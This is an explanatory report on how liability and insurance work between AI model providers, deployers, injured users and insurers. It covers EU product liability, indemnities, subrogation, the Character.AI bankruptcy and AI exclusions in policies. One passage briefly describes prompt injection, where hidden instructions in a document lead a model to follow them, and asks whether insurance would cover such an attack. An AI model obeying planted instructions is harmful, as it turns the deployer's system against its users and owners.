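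The developer of an open-weight model cannot force anyone to install a safety update. If a deployer ignored one, the developer could argue that the installation was beyond its control.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. A deployer that downloads a model from a university might therefore have no developer to share liability with. A company that releases a free model to attract paying customers would find it harder to claim the exemption. Courts have not yet decided whether a model with public weights but secret training data counts as open source.

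### Defences for the component maker

A model provider sued over a medication app could try to prove that the app maker's design or instructions caused the defect. Like the US component-parts rule, this defence should protect the provider if the app had removed the units from prescriptions. The defence is less certain to succeed if the app let a general-purpose model choose doses without a safety check, because the model would still have misread a clear prescription.

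The development risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a provider cannot rely on its own ignorance. An error that occurs once in 500 requests is discoverable, because a large enough test would probably reveal it. A provider might have more success with behaviour that no known test could reveal. Countries can restrict this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

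A provider is also not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. The provider cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the model, but the patient's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the compensation. No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so a liability cap has no effect.

If the provider is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue the product's importer or the provider's authorised representative in the EU. This matters because most leading providers are American.

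### When a deployer modifies the model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The safety rules for that type of product determine which changes are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases or changes an existing one.

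Retraining a general model on medical records so that it can select doses might meet both conditions, but writing better instructions for a customer service chatbot probably would not.

A deployer that sells a finished app is already liable for defective components as the app's manufacturer, so the rule adds little to its liability. The rule matters more for a company that retrains a model and supplies the new version to other businesses. That company can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the model it had not changed. This may be almost impossible, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour well beyond the intended task.

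The original provider may also be liable. If it authorised or consented to the modification, the change was within its control. Many providers sell a service for adapting their models, so they would struggle to argue that the adapted model is somebody else's product. An open-weight licence that lets anyone modify the model is harder to classify, because under the European Union's recitals, making a combination technically possible does not amount to consent.

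### Who can recover from whom

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law.

A liability cap can matter again at this stage. Suppose a patient collects €2 million from an app maker whose contract caps the model provider's liability at the past year's fees, which were €100,000. If the cap is valid, the app maker can recover at most 5% of what it paid. If the patient sues the provider instead, the provider must pay the full €2 million and pursue the app maker for its share. The patient's choice of defendant may affect which company bears most of the loss.

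A software firm with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million can agree with the maker of the finished product that the maker will not seek repayment from the firm. The agreement does not change the injured person's rights. The rule might protect a small firm that sells safety filters to app makers, but the leading model providers are far too large to qualify.

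Deployers could argue that this rule implicitly bans similar agreements for larger companies. Providers would reply that the directive otherwise leaves these claims to national law, which often allows businesses to limit them by contract.

### Evidence from the AI Act

The AI Act could help both patients and deployers obtain evidence. It requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for businesses that build on them. Many free open-source models are exempt. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

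If the documentation warned that the model was unreliable with medical units, the provider could argue that the app maker should have added a check. If it described the model as reliable with these units, the app maker would have good evidence against the provider. A patient would not normally receive these documents but could ask a court to order their disclosure.

The AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs of their operation, and an app that helps choose treatments would often count as high-risk. Under the directive, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective. But in 2026 the EU amended the act to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, a patient would have to find a logging requirement elsewhere, such as in medical device law.

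### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The proposal covered any type of damage that national law compensates, including harm to businesses, but it would not have created a new right to compensation for pure economic loss. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped, for example, a job applicant who suffered discrimination from a hiring tool.

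The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, but that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act mainly regulates companies' conduct and gives victims no general right to damages, so it does not replace the withdrawn proposal.

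### A fault that injures patients

Suppose a provider releases a model in January 2027, and several new medication apps in Germany use it. The model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, and 1,000 patients are injured, each with damages of €200,000. The apps' records show that the prescriptions were clear.

The patients have a strong case against both the provider and the app makers. Misreading a clear prescription looks like an obvious malfunction, and poisoning is a typical result of an overdose. Careful testing does not protect the provider if the error was discoverable. If an app maker is insolvent, its patients can still recover full compensation from the provider.

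The total bill is €200 million. Germany's previous product liability law capped compensation for injuries from the same defect at €85 million, so each patient would have received at most €85,000 without proving fault. The new directive forbids such caps. This matters most to a provider whose model is in many products, because a single defect can injure enough people to exceed a cap.

### A fault that only costs businesses money

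If the update instead makes a customer service chatbot promise discounts that 500 shops must honour, at a cost of €4,000 each, the shops lose €2 million and can recover nothing under the directive. Most are companies, which have no right to claim. A shopkeeper trading without a company is a natural person, but the loss is purely economic, which the directive does not cover.

The result is the same if the model's error burns out a factory's motor, because the factory uses the motor only for work. These businesses must rely on their contracts and national law, including any controls on unfair terms. In most countries, the provider's liability cap could therefore still limit how much they recover.

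## How those who pay recover from others up the chain

The first party to pay for an upstream failure often did not cause it. A patient hurt by a medication app may sue the app's maker because it is the only company the patient knows. A shop that loses money through a faulty chatbot may claim on its own insurance. The app maker or the insurer can then try to pass the cost to the model provider. An app maker can enforce an indemnity or claim contribution from the provider as a fellow wrongdoer. An insurer can use subrogation, which means suing in its customer's place.

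### Enforcing an indemnity

A deployer with an indemnity has to show that the claim is of a kind the indemnity covers and that it met the conditions, such as giving prompt notice and letting the provider run the defence. It usually doesn't have to prove that the provider was careless. If the deployer settles before telling the provider, US courts may require it to prove that it was liable. If the provider had notice and refused to help, it can usually dispute only whether the settlement was reasonable.

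The wording also determines when the provider must pay. Under California law, a promise to cover liability falls due once the deployer owes the money, but a promise to cover losses falls due only after the deployer has paid. A deployer that can't afford to pay a judgment may therefore get nothing from a promise to cover losses.

The leading providers' standard indemnities cover copyright claims but not claims over wrong answers, so they would not help the maker of the medication app. State law sometimes provides indemnity when the contract does not. Texas requires manufacturers, including makers of components, to indemnify sellers for the cost of product liability suits, except for losses caused by the seller's own negligence. The app maker would have to persuade a court that the model is a product, and it would lose some or all of this protection if it was negligent in not checking the doses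 itself.

### Claiming contribution

Contribution lets a wrongdoer that has paid more than its share recover the excess from another wrongdoer liable for the same harm. In the earlier example, a patient suffered $10 million of harm, and the app maker was 60% at fault, the provider 30% and the patient 10%. In a state with full joint liability, a solvent app maker might pay the patient the whole $9 million and then claim $3 million from the provider. In a state such as Florida, the app maker would owe only its $6 million share and normally have nothing to recover.

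To win the $3 million, the app maker must prove that the provider was liable to the patient. It therefore needs much the same evidence about testing and causation that the patient would have needed.

This makes contribution a poor remedy for purely financial losses, because the provider often owes the end customer no duty in tort. New York's highest court went further in *Board of Education v. Sargent, Webster, Crenshaw & Folley* (1987), holding that a company cannot claim contribution when it is liable only for economic loss from a breach of contract. A chatbot maker that reimburses 500 shops for mistaken discounts would have to rely on its contract with the provider to recover the money.

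In California and many other states, the provider can also block contribution claims from the other defendants by first settling with the patient in good faith. If the provider settled for $1.5 million under such a rule, the app maker could deduct that amount from the $9 million but could not pursue the provider for the rest of its $3 million share. Courts check that the settlement is not far too low.

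A liability cap in the supply contract may also limit a contribution claim if it covers all claims between the two companies, in contract or tort. OpenAI could have demanded the same $3 million back under the customer indemnity in its May 2025 agreement, which requires the customer to reimburse OpenAI, unless a court refused to apply it to OpenAI's own negligence.

### How subrogation works

An insurer's right to sue in its customer's place may come from the insurance policy or from equity, a body of judge-made rules that prevents a wrongdoer from escaping liability because someone else paid. Either way, the insurer must prove that it paid a loss the policy covered and that the customer had a valid claim against the wrongdoer.

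The insurer gets no better rights than its customer had. If the deployer's contract with the provider excludes lost profits, caps damages at $200,000 and requires arbitration, those terms normally bind the insurer too.

A waiver of subrogation goes further, because the customer agrees in advance that its insurer won't sue the supplier. Such waivers are common in leases and construction contracts, where each side agrees to rely on its own insurance. Suppose an insurer pays a deployer $150,000 after a provider breaks a promise about security. Under a $200,000 cap, the insurer could still recover the whole amount, but under a waiver it could recover nothing. Many policies allow customers to sign a waiver before a loss, but a deployer that gives up its claim after the loss may forfeit its cover.

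### The insurers' suit against Blackbaud

A lawsuit over ordinary software shows how subrogation works when one failure harms many customers. Blackbaud sells donor-management software to schools and charities and hosts their donor data on its own servers. In 2020 an attacker spent several months in those servers, copied data and threatened to publish it unless Blackbaud paid a ransom. In July, Blackbaud told customers they did not need to do anything because the attacker had not reached their donors' personal information. In September it acknowledged that the attacker might have obtained some unencrypted bank details, social security numbers and passwords.

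Chief Justice Seitz (2026), in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, sets out what this cost the customers. Blackbaud gave them a "Toolkit" with instructions for their own investigations. They hired forensic firms and lawyers, sent letters to donors and paid for credit monitoring. Travelers and three other insurers covered 97 of them. Travelers paid about $1.56 million and the other three paid more than $600,000, an average of roughly $22,000 per customer. An insurer with dozens of similar claims might sue a software company over losses of that size, though few schools would. Travelers also sought the $550,000 that its policyholders had paid in deductibles.

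All 97 customers had signed identical contracts under New York law. Blackbaud had promised to maintain commercially reasonable security, give notice of a breach within 72 hours and make reasonable efforts to limit the damage. The insurers alleged that it had kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers that missed security updates, and had ignored an analyst's warnings.

The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the insurers' complaints in March 2024. It dismissed their amended complaints in April 2025, this time for good. The insurers had described the customers' losses together, and the judge wanted separate details for each one:

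- how the breach had affected its data
- which privacy laws it had to obey
- what kinds of expense it had incurred

The judge thought Blackbaud could not defend itself without these details. For example, some schools might have sent their donors letters that the law didn't require. The judge relied on New York cases in which hospitals and health insurers had sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating patients they did not identify.

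The judge also found no adequate link between the expenses and any broken promise. In the judge's view, making Blackbaud pay under its promise to limit the damage would have amounted to strict liability for every data breach.

### What the Delaware Supreme Court changed

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal on 13 February 2026. In Delaware, a complaint has to give the defendant notice of the claim, and a court dismisses it only if the plaintiff could not win under any reasonably conceivable circumstances. The justices held that the insurers had met this standard by naming every customer, identifying the contract they shared, explaining how Blackbaud had allegedly broken it and describing similar expenses. The tobacco cases were different because they involved unidentified people with very different illnesses.

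Seitz was not persuaded that Blackbaud was at a disadvantage, since it controlled the servers, knew what the attacker had reached, and could learn in discovery what each customer had spent. To show causation, the insurers had relied on several broken security promises, not only the promise to limit the damage. Under New York law, a breach must be a "substantial factor" in causing the loss, and a jury normally decides whether it was.

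The ruling makes small claims cheaper to start. Under the law firm Shumaker's reading, insurers can leave the details of each customer's response until discovery if they can identify their customers and tie them to a common contract and a common breach. They still have to produce those details eventually, so they save the most if the supplier settles early. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that Amy Mushahwar, a privacy lawyer, expects the ruling to give insurers leverage in settlement talks.

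### What the Blackbaud case has not decided

The justices sent the case back to the Superior Court without deciding whether Blackbaud broke its contract or owes anyone money. The insurers must still prove the breach and their losses there. A policyholders' lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Halprin in Law360* (2026) described the decision's grounds as technical and procedural.

The effect of the liability cap is also undecided. The justices noted that Blackbaud could ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on any losses the contract caps or excludes. An insurers' lawyer told Gross that the exclusion of consequential loss and gross negligence also remain unresolved. New York courts do not let a grossly negligent party rely on a contract's limits on its liability. The insurers did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claims, so proving gross negligence would help them mainly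 by overcoming those limits, as it might help Delta.

An insurer that combines its customers' claims is still limited by each customer's separate cap. Suppose two customers each have a $50,000 cap, and one loses $10,000 while the other loses $90,000. Their insurer can recover at most $60,000 of the $100,000, because it can't apply the first customer's unused $40,000 to the second customer's loss.

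Customers and insurers may also disagree about how to divide the money. If a school lost $60,000, paid a $20,000 deductible and received $40,000 from its insurer, a later recovery of $30,000 would not cover both their losses. Many states by default compensate the customer first, which would give the school $20,000 and the insurer $10,000. A policy can put the insurer first, leaving the school with none of the recovery. One lawyer told Gross that policyholders might intervene in combined suits to protect their own losses.

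Subrogation was a small part of Blackbaud's total bill. The company paid $3 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission over misleading disclosures, $49.5 million to a group of states and the District of Columbia, and $6.75 million to California. Together, those payments were about 27 times what the insurers had paid out. Even so, Mushahwar worries that insuring every customer's losses would be prohibitively expensive for software companies. She expects some to rewrite their contracts to limit liability or subrogation. Insurers may then read those contracts before they sell a policy.

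A similar suit against a model provider would be harder to win. Deployers on standard terms have the same contract, as Blackbaud's customers did, and a data leak could cause them similar expenses. After a faulty update, though, one deployer might have to pay refunds, another might lose a major client, and a third might notice nothing, so the provider could argue that the claims resemble the tobacco cases. The contracts are a bigger obstacle. Blackbaud had promised reasonable security, but Anthropic promises almost nothing about the quality of its models' answers, so an insurer would struggle to find a broken promise. Anthropic and OpenAI also require arbitration, and it is unclear whether an insurer could combine 97 customers' claims that way.

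### When the deployer cannot pay

When a company files for bankruptcy in the US, most lawsuits against it stop immediately. People the company injured must file claims with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. They are usually unsecured creditors, so they get paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy, and they often receive only part of what the company owes them.

When a deployer goes bankrupt, its rights against its provider become part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets that pays creditors. Suppose a provider's error injures patients, and the bankrupt app maker owes them $5 million and other unsecured creditors $15 million. Its only asset is a claim against the provider, capped at $200,000. Even if the estate recovers the full $200,000 and spends nothing to bring the claim, each creditor gets one cent on the dollar, so the patients share $50,000.

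Injured patients would do better to sue the provider directly in tort, where the cap does not bind them. The deployer's bankruptcy doesn't normally stop such a suit. In a state with full joint liability, the provider might pay the whole $9 million award in the earlier example and claim the deployer's $6 million share from the estate. If unsecured creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, the provider gets back $600,000. The bankruptcy court will also reject the provider's claim while it is uncertain whether the provider will have to pay the patient.

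### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, the company in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had developed models as well as the app, so it was not a typical deployer, but users who sued it also sued Google, a much richer company further up the chain. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that it blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive also cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The injury suits were therefore probably only one cause of its failure.

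The company auctioned its assets on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for "certain Company claims". The court has yet to approve either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

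Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The rest may include debts the buyer agrees to take over. Together with Disney's $20 million, the sales would bring in $44.7 million, which is less than the company's reported debts of $50 million even before bankruptcy costs. It is unclear whether the debt figure includes injury claims that no court has yet valued.

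### Where injured users' claims stand

Families who had already sued may be in a better position than those who had not. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that the January 2026 settlement in Garcia's case was still pending in late February, while lawyers argued over their fees. Those families probably keep any settlement money Character.AI paid before it filed for bankruptcy, but they have to claim anything it still owed from the estate, like other creditors. Google would still owe whatever it had promised.

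Other private suits and state investigations continue, according to The News International. The bankruptcy stops most private plaintiffs from pursuing the company in the ordinary courts. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer protection laws, but must collect any penalty for past conduct through the bankruptcy.

The sale is meant to free the buyer from these claims. US bankruptcy law allows a company to sell assets "free and clear" of claims if it meets certain conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains, and Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale on those terms. Buyers pay more for a business without old lawsuits attached, which can benefit creditors as a group. But an injured user can then recover only from the money left in the estate, even while the app keeps earning revenue for its new owner.

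Smirks and Pangs first agreed in November to pay $10 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, that contract required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. The judge could still change or reject that protection.

Such protection can last for many years. When General Motors sold most of its business to a new company in 2009, the court's order protected the new company from claims against the old one. Texas sued the new company over data privacy in August 2024, and the company used the 2009 order to have allegations struck from the suit, as JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit* recounts. But in 2016 a federal appeals court had held that the order did not bar certain claims over defective ignition switches,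 because the old company had known of the defect and had not given the car owners proper notice of the sale. Character.AI users who were harmed but did not receive adequate notice might make a similar argument.

The buyer is responsible for what it does after the sale closes. Some cases will span that date. If an adult user became dependent on a chatbot in 2025 and came to harm in 2027, the buyer would probably blame the earlier conversations, for which it had bought protection. The user would have to show what the buyer did wrong.

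### Who else injured users could sue

The complaint in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024) named the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as defendants. If the company went bankrupt, its bankruptcy would not normally protect the other defendants. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release third parties from injured people's claims without those people's consent.

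Google could easily pay a large judgment, but a new plaintiff would still have to prove the allegations about its role, because *Garcia* settled before they were tested. The founders' personal wealth may be easier to collect than the company's assets, but a plaintiff must show that the founders themselves committed a wrong, since running a company does not make someone liable for its debts.

Injured users can also seek payment from any liability insurance Character.AI bought. Bankruptcy courts often let a suit continue for that purpose but limit payment to what the policy covers.

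Users' most important evidence against any of these defendants is often their chats. Character.AI has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects their privacy but leaves the records of many potential plaintiffs with a company that is closing down. Unless the court or the company ensures those records survive, a family that has not yet sued could lose the evidence it needs against both Character.AI and Google.

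## What a deployer's insurance pays

A deployer that can't recover a loss from its provider may be able to claim it from an insurer. Insurance can cover lost profits, which the leading providers' standard contracts generally exclude. But each policy pays only for certain events and losses, and much of the wording was written before businesses built products on foundation models.

### Which policy covers which loss

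A cyber policy covers computer-related losses, such as the cost of investigating a data breach and notifying the people affected. Many also replace income the policyholder loses while its systems are down. Dependent business interruption cover extends this to income lost because a supplier's system failed, so it matters most when a model provider goes offline.

Professional liability insurance for technology firms, or tech E&O (errors and omissions), pays claims by customers who lost money because the firm's product or service failed. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to other people's property. Dedicated AI policies explicitly cover particular AI failures, such as wrong answers.

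The table shows the usual position, although wording varies between policies.

| Loss | Cyber | Tech E&O | General liability | Dedicated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own income, while the provider is offline | Yes, with dependent business interruption cover | No | No | Some policies |
| Customers' claims for money lost in an outage | Usually no | Yes, if the deployer is liable | No | Some policies |
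| Customers' claims for money lost through wrong answers | Usually no | Probably, unless the policy excludes AI | No | Many policies |
| Deployer's own income, because answers got worse | Usually no | No | No | Some policies |
| Injury, or damage to a customer's property | No | Usually no | Yes, unless the policy excludes AI | Some policies |
| Leaked personal data | Yes | Sometimes | Usually no | Some policies |

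Liability insurance pays only what the deployer legally owes. In the earlier example of a chatbot that mistakenly promised discounts, 500 shops lost $2 million and the deployer could recover at most $200,000 from its provider. A tech E&O policy might pay most of the remaining $1.8 million. If the deployer's contracts had barred the shops' claims, the deployer's insurer would owe nothing and the shops would bear the loss, unless they had their own insurance.

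Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a business took on by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. These could include the indemnities that deployers give their providers. If OpenAI had used its May 2025 terms to demand that a deployer pay OpenAI's legal costs, the deployer's insurer might have refused to cover those costs.

### Triggers, waiting periods and limits

A policy's trigger is the event that makes it pay. Cyber insurers first covered interruptions caused by attacks, such as hacking or malicious software. Many policies now also cover "system failure", which usually means an accidental outage. The CrowdStrike crash and OpenAI's June 2025 outage both began with updates, not attacks, so a policy with only an attack trigger would have paid for neither.

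Some dependent business interruption policies cover only failures at suppliers that have a contract with the policyholder. A shop that uses Fin might then be covered if Intercom's systems failed, but not if OpenAI's did. Many policies also exclude losses from government orders, which could have ruled out claims over the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026.

Three other terms reduce the payment. The waiting period is how long an outage must last before cover begins, commonly eight to twelve hours. The retention is the part of the loss that the policyholder bears, like the deductible in car insurance. A sublimit caps what the policy pays for one kind of loss, and insurers often set a lower one for a supplier's failure than for the policyholder's own.

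Suppose a deployer loses $20,000 an hour while its provider is offline for 20 hours. Its policy has an eight-hour waiting period, a $50,000 retention and a $100,000 sublimit for suppliers' outages. Before the sublimit, the insurer would owe:

$20,000 × (20 − 8) − $50,000 = $190,000

The sublimit reduces this to $100,000, so the deployer bears $300,000 of its $400,000 loss. Some policies count the loss from the first hour if the outage lasts longer than the waiting period.

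Model outages are often too short to qualify. The worst of OpenAI's June 2025 outage lasted about six hours, so a deployer whose policy had an eight-hour waiting period might have received nothing. The insurer could also have argued that the service was never interrupted, because it still answered about three in four API requests.

### Southwest's claim for a system failure

Even when an outage clearly triggers a policy, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about which costs the outage caused. Southwest Airlines has spent much of the past decade in such a dispute. A computer failure on 20 July 2016 disrupted its flights for three days, and about 476,000 customers had a flight cancelled or delayed by at least two hours.

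Weeks earlier, Southwest had bought a cyber policy from AIG that covered losses "solely as a result of a System Failure". Other insurers sold it additional cover in layers, each paying only once the loss exceeded the layers below. Liberty's layer covered up to $10 million of losses above $50 million. Southwest estimated its loss at more than $77 million, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Southwest Airlines v. Liberty Insurance* (2024). By March 2018 AIG and the other insurers below Liberty had paid $50 million, but Liberty refused to pay.

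Liberty disputed five kinds of cost, worth about $35.4 million in total:

- $16.6 million in half-price promotional codes
- $7.4 million in refunds for alternative travel arrangements, such as buses, rental cars and hotels
- $6.6 million in travel vouchers
- $3.6 million in frequent-flier points
- $1.2 million in advertising costs, after Southwest extended a sale by a week

Without these costs, the covered loss falls to about $42 million and does not reach Liberty's layer. If the court allows about $8 million of them, Liberty starts paying, and at about $18 million it owes the full $10 million.

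Liberty argued that Southwest's own business decisions had caused these costs, and the trial judge agreed in 2022. The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in January 2024, reasoning that the decisions were part of a causal chain that began with the computer failure. It relied partly on an old Texas insurance case in which a gunshot wound led to gangrene and the loss of a foot. The court in that case held that the gunshot was the sole cause of the loss because the gangrene followed from it.

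The appeals court did not approve all of the $35.4 million. Liberty had objected that Southwest could "literally dictate the amount of its own 'loss.'" The judges answered that insurance should put the airline where it would have been without the failure, not in a better position. Southwest would therefore have to justify the promotional codes, which people unaffected by the disruption might have used, and a week of advertising after a one-day interruption.

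Liberty also relied on an exclusion for "consequential damages", a phrase that usually bars claims for lost profits in a supply contract. The court read it narrowly because the same policy expressly covered up to 120 days of lost income, and Liberty's reading would have cancelled that coverage.

On 27 January 2026 the trial court sided with Southwest on the meaning of "loss", according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026). It held that, for costs Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption, "but for" simply means "except for". The court also let Southwest keep arguing that Liberty had acted in bad faith, which requires proving that Liberty knew or should have known that coverage was reasonably clear. If Southwest also qualifies for triple damages, a $10 million claim could become $30 million. More than nine years after the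 outage, the court had not decided how much Liberty owed.

A deployer that gives its customers credits after an outage could make the same argument if its policy defines loss as broadly. But few deployers could afford years in court over a claim of a few hundred thousand dollars.

### United's claim after the CrowdStrike outage

United Airlines is in a similar dispute, this time after a supplier's failure. It cancelled more than 1,600 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage and puts its covered losses at $113.6 million, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. That figure includes $20.4 million for stranded passengers' meals, hotels and travel credits.

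United's retention is $50 million, and eight insurers provided up to $200 million of cover above it. One of them, Homesite, agreed to pay up to $5 million above $95 million. United's figures are consistent only if that $95 million includes the retention. United alleges that Homesite is the only one of the eight to refuse payment.

Homesite calls the passenger payments "operational choices" that United made without its written consent, and argues that United has identified no specific law requiring them. United replies that the US transport department directed it to compensate passengers and that each violation carried a penalty of $75,000. This dispute could decide whether Homesite pays anything, because without the $20.4 million in passenger payments, United's loss falls to $93.2 million, just below the level at which Homesite's layer appears to start.

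Homesite also told the court that third parties have already fully compensated United for its losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. It is unclear whether CrowdStrike is one of them. Homesite says United wants to count such payments towards the $50 million it has to bear itself, whereas Homesite would subtract them from the total loss. If the payments were $30 million, United's method would leave the insured loss unchanged, while Homesite's would reduce the total loss to $83.6 million, too little to reach Homesite's layer.

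Southwest's policy had a clause that required the insurer to subtract from its payment what Southwest recovered elsewhere. Under such a clause, a deployer that recovers $200,000 from its provider may receive $200,000 less from its insurer. If the deployer recovers nothing, the insurer can pay and then pursue the provider through subrogation.

The two sides also disagree about revenue that United says it lost on flights that ran as scheduled. Homesite argues that United has not shown that the missing passengers would not have rebooked. A deployer could face the same objection if shoppers who found its chatbot offline in the morning came back to buy in the afternoon.

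Mediation failed in April 2026. In July, United and Homesite filed competing suits in an Illinois federal court within a day of each other, according to *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (Mealey's, 2026). The court scheduled a status hearing for 10 September, so the case is at an early stage.

The other insurers' payments do not oblige Homesite to pay. Jonathan Meer, a lawyer quoted in Wilson Elser's *Meer Quoted in Law360 on the Coverage Implications of United's CrowdStrike Fight* (2026), points out that insurers of upper layers can assess a claim for themselves. A large deployer that buys cover in layers may therefore have to persuade several insurers of the same claim.

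### When the model keeps running but gives wrong answers

In both airline cases, computers had stopped working, whereas a model that gives wrong answers is still running. During the serving bugs of August and September 2025, Claude continued to answer most requests, and nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. A deployer that lost customers because of bad answers would struggle to show either a security failure or a system failure, so its cyber policy would probably not cover the loss.

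Even an attack may not fit the policy's wording. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads them follows them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of unclear cover, because an insurer could dispute whether it counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The attacker may never have entered the system, only supplied text that the deployer had designed it to read.

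Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is a better fit when a model gives wrong answers, because it covers mistakes in the deployer's service and doesn't require an attack or outage. But it pays claims that others bring against the deployer, not the deployer's own lost income. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) concludes that even cyber and technology liability policies leave businesses exposed to significant harms specific to AI.

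Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, came to a similar view. It found that common policies often do not address invented answers, discrimination by models or a gradual decline in performance, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Gallagher Re worked on the report with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. A policy that does not address a risk may still cover it.

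### Policies that do not mention AI

A policy provides silent AI cover when it neither expressly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. This can help a deployer. If a tech E&O policy covers errors in the deployer's software service and does not mention AI, a mistaken discount from a chatbot is arguably an error like any other. US courts also tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, though the deployer may have to sue to get paid.

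For their September 2026 report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, read policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but the largest group does neither (summarised in Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). An insurer may exclude AI in one kind of policy and not mention it in another.

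RAND identified the exclusions directly in filings but inferred the size of the silent group by elimination, so that figure is less certain. The filings cover only the "admitted" market, where states license insurers and review their policy forms. RAND found no standalone AI policies there. Specialist insurers can sell such policies outside that market, but if one of those insurers fails, state guarantee funds generally won't pay a deployer's claim.

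A study by AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, found that silent cover for agents was concentrated in cyber, tech E&O, general liability, and directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the co-authors, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC would gain if businesses bought separate AI cover, and Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if insurers, rather than the two companies, paid for agents' mistakes.

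Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but public records contain little information about upstream failures. Of the 713 public incidents involving generative AI that RAND examined, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. In a separate database of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. A brief outage or a wrong price given by a shop's chatbot would rarely appear in either database.

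The counts also depend on the database. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which patent claims made up 11.9% of AI-related cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Together, these shares are much smaller than RAND's 60%, though RAND's category is broader. Gallagher also found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, which helps explain why insurers are adding exclusions before they have much data on losses.

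### The new exclusions

Insurers went through a similar change with cyber risks. Older property and liability policies did not mention hacking, so they sometimes covered losses that insurers had never priced. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the same change is happening with AI, only faster.

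The Insurance Services Office, or ISO, writes standard policy forms for US insurers. Its forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, according to Hinton. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI:

| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
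| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

If a patient takes a dangerous dose because the model behind a medication app confused units, the CG 40 47 exclusion could remove the app maker's general liability cover for the injury, and the CG 35 08 exclusion could remove its product cover. A third exclusion, CG 40 48, would leave both in place.

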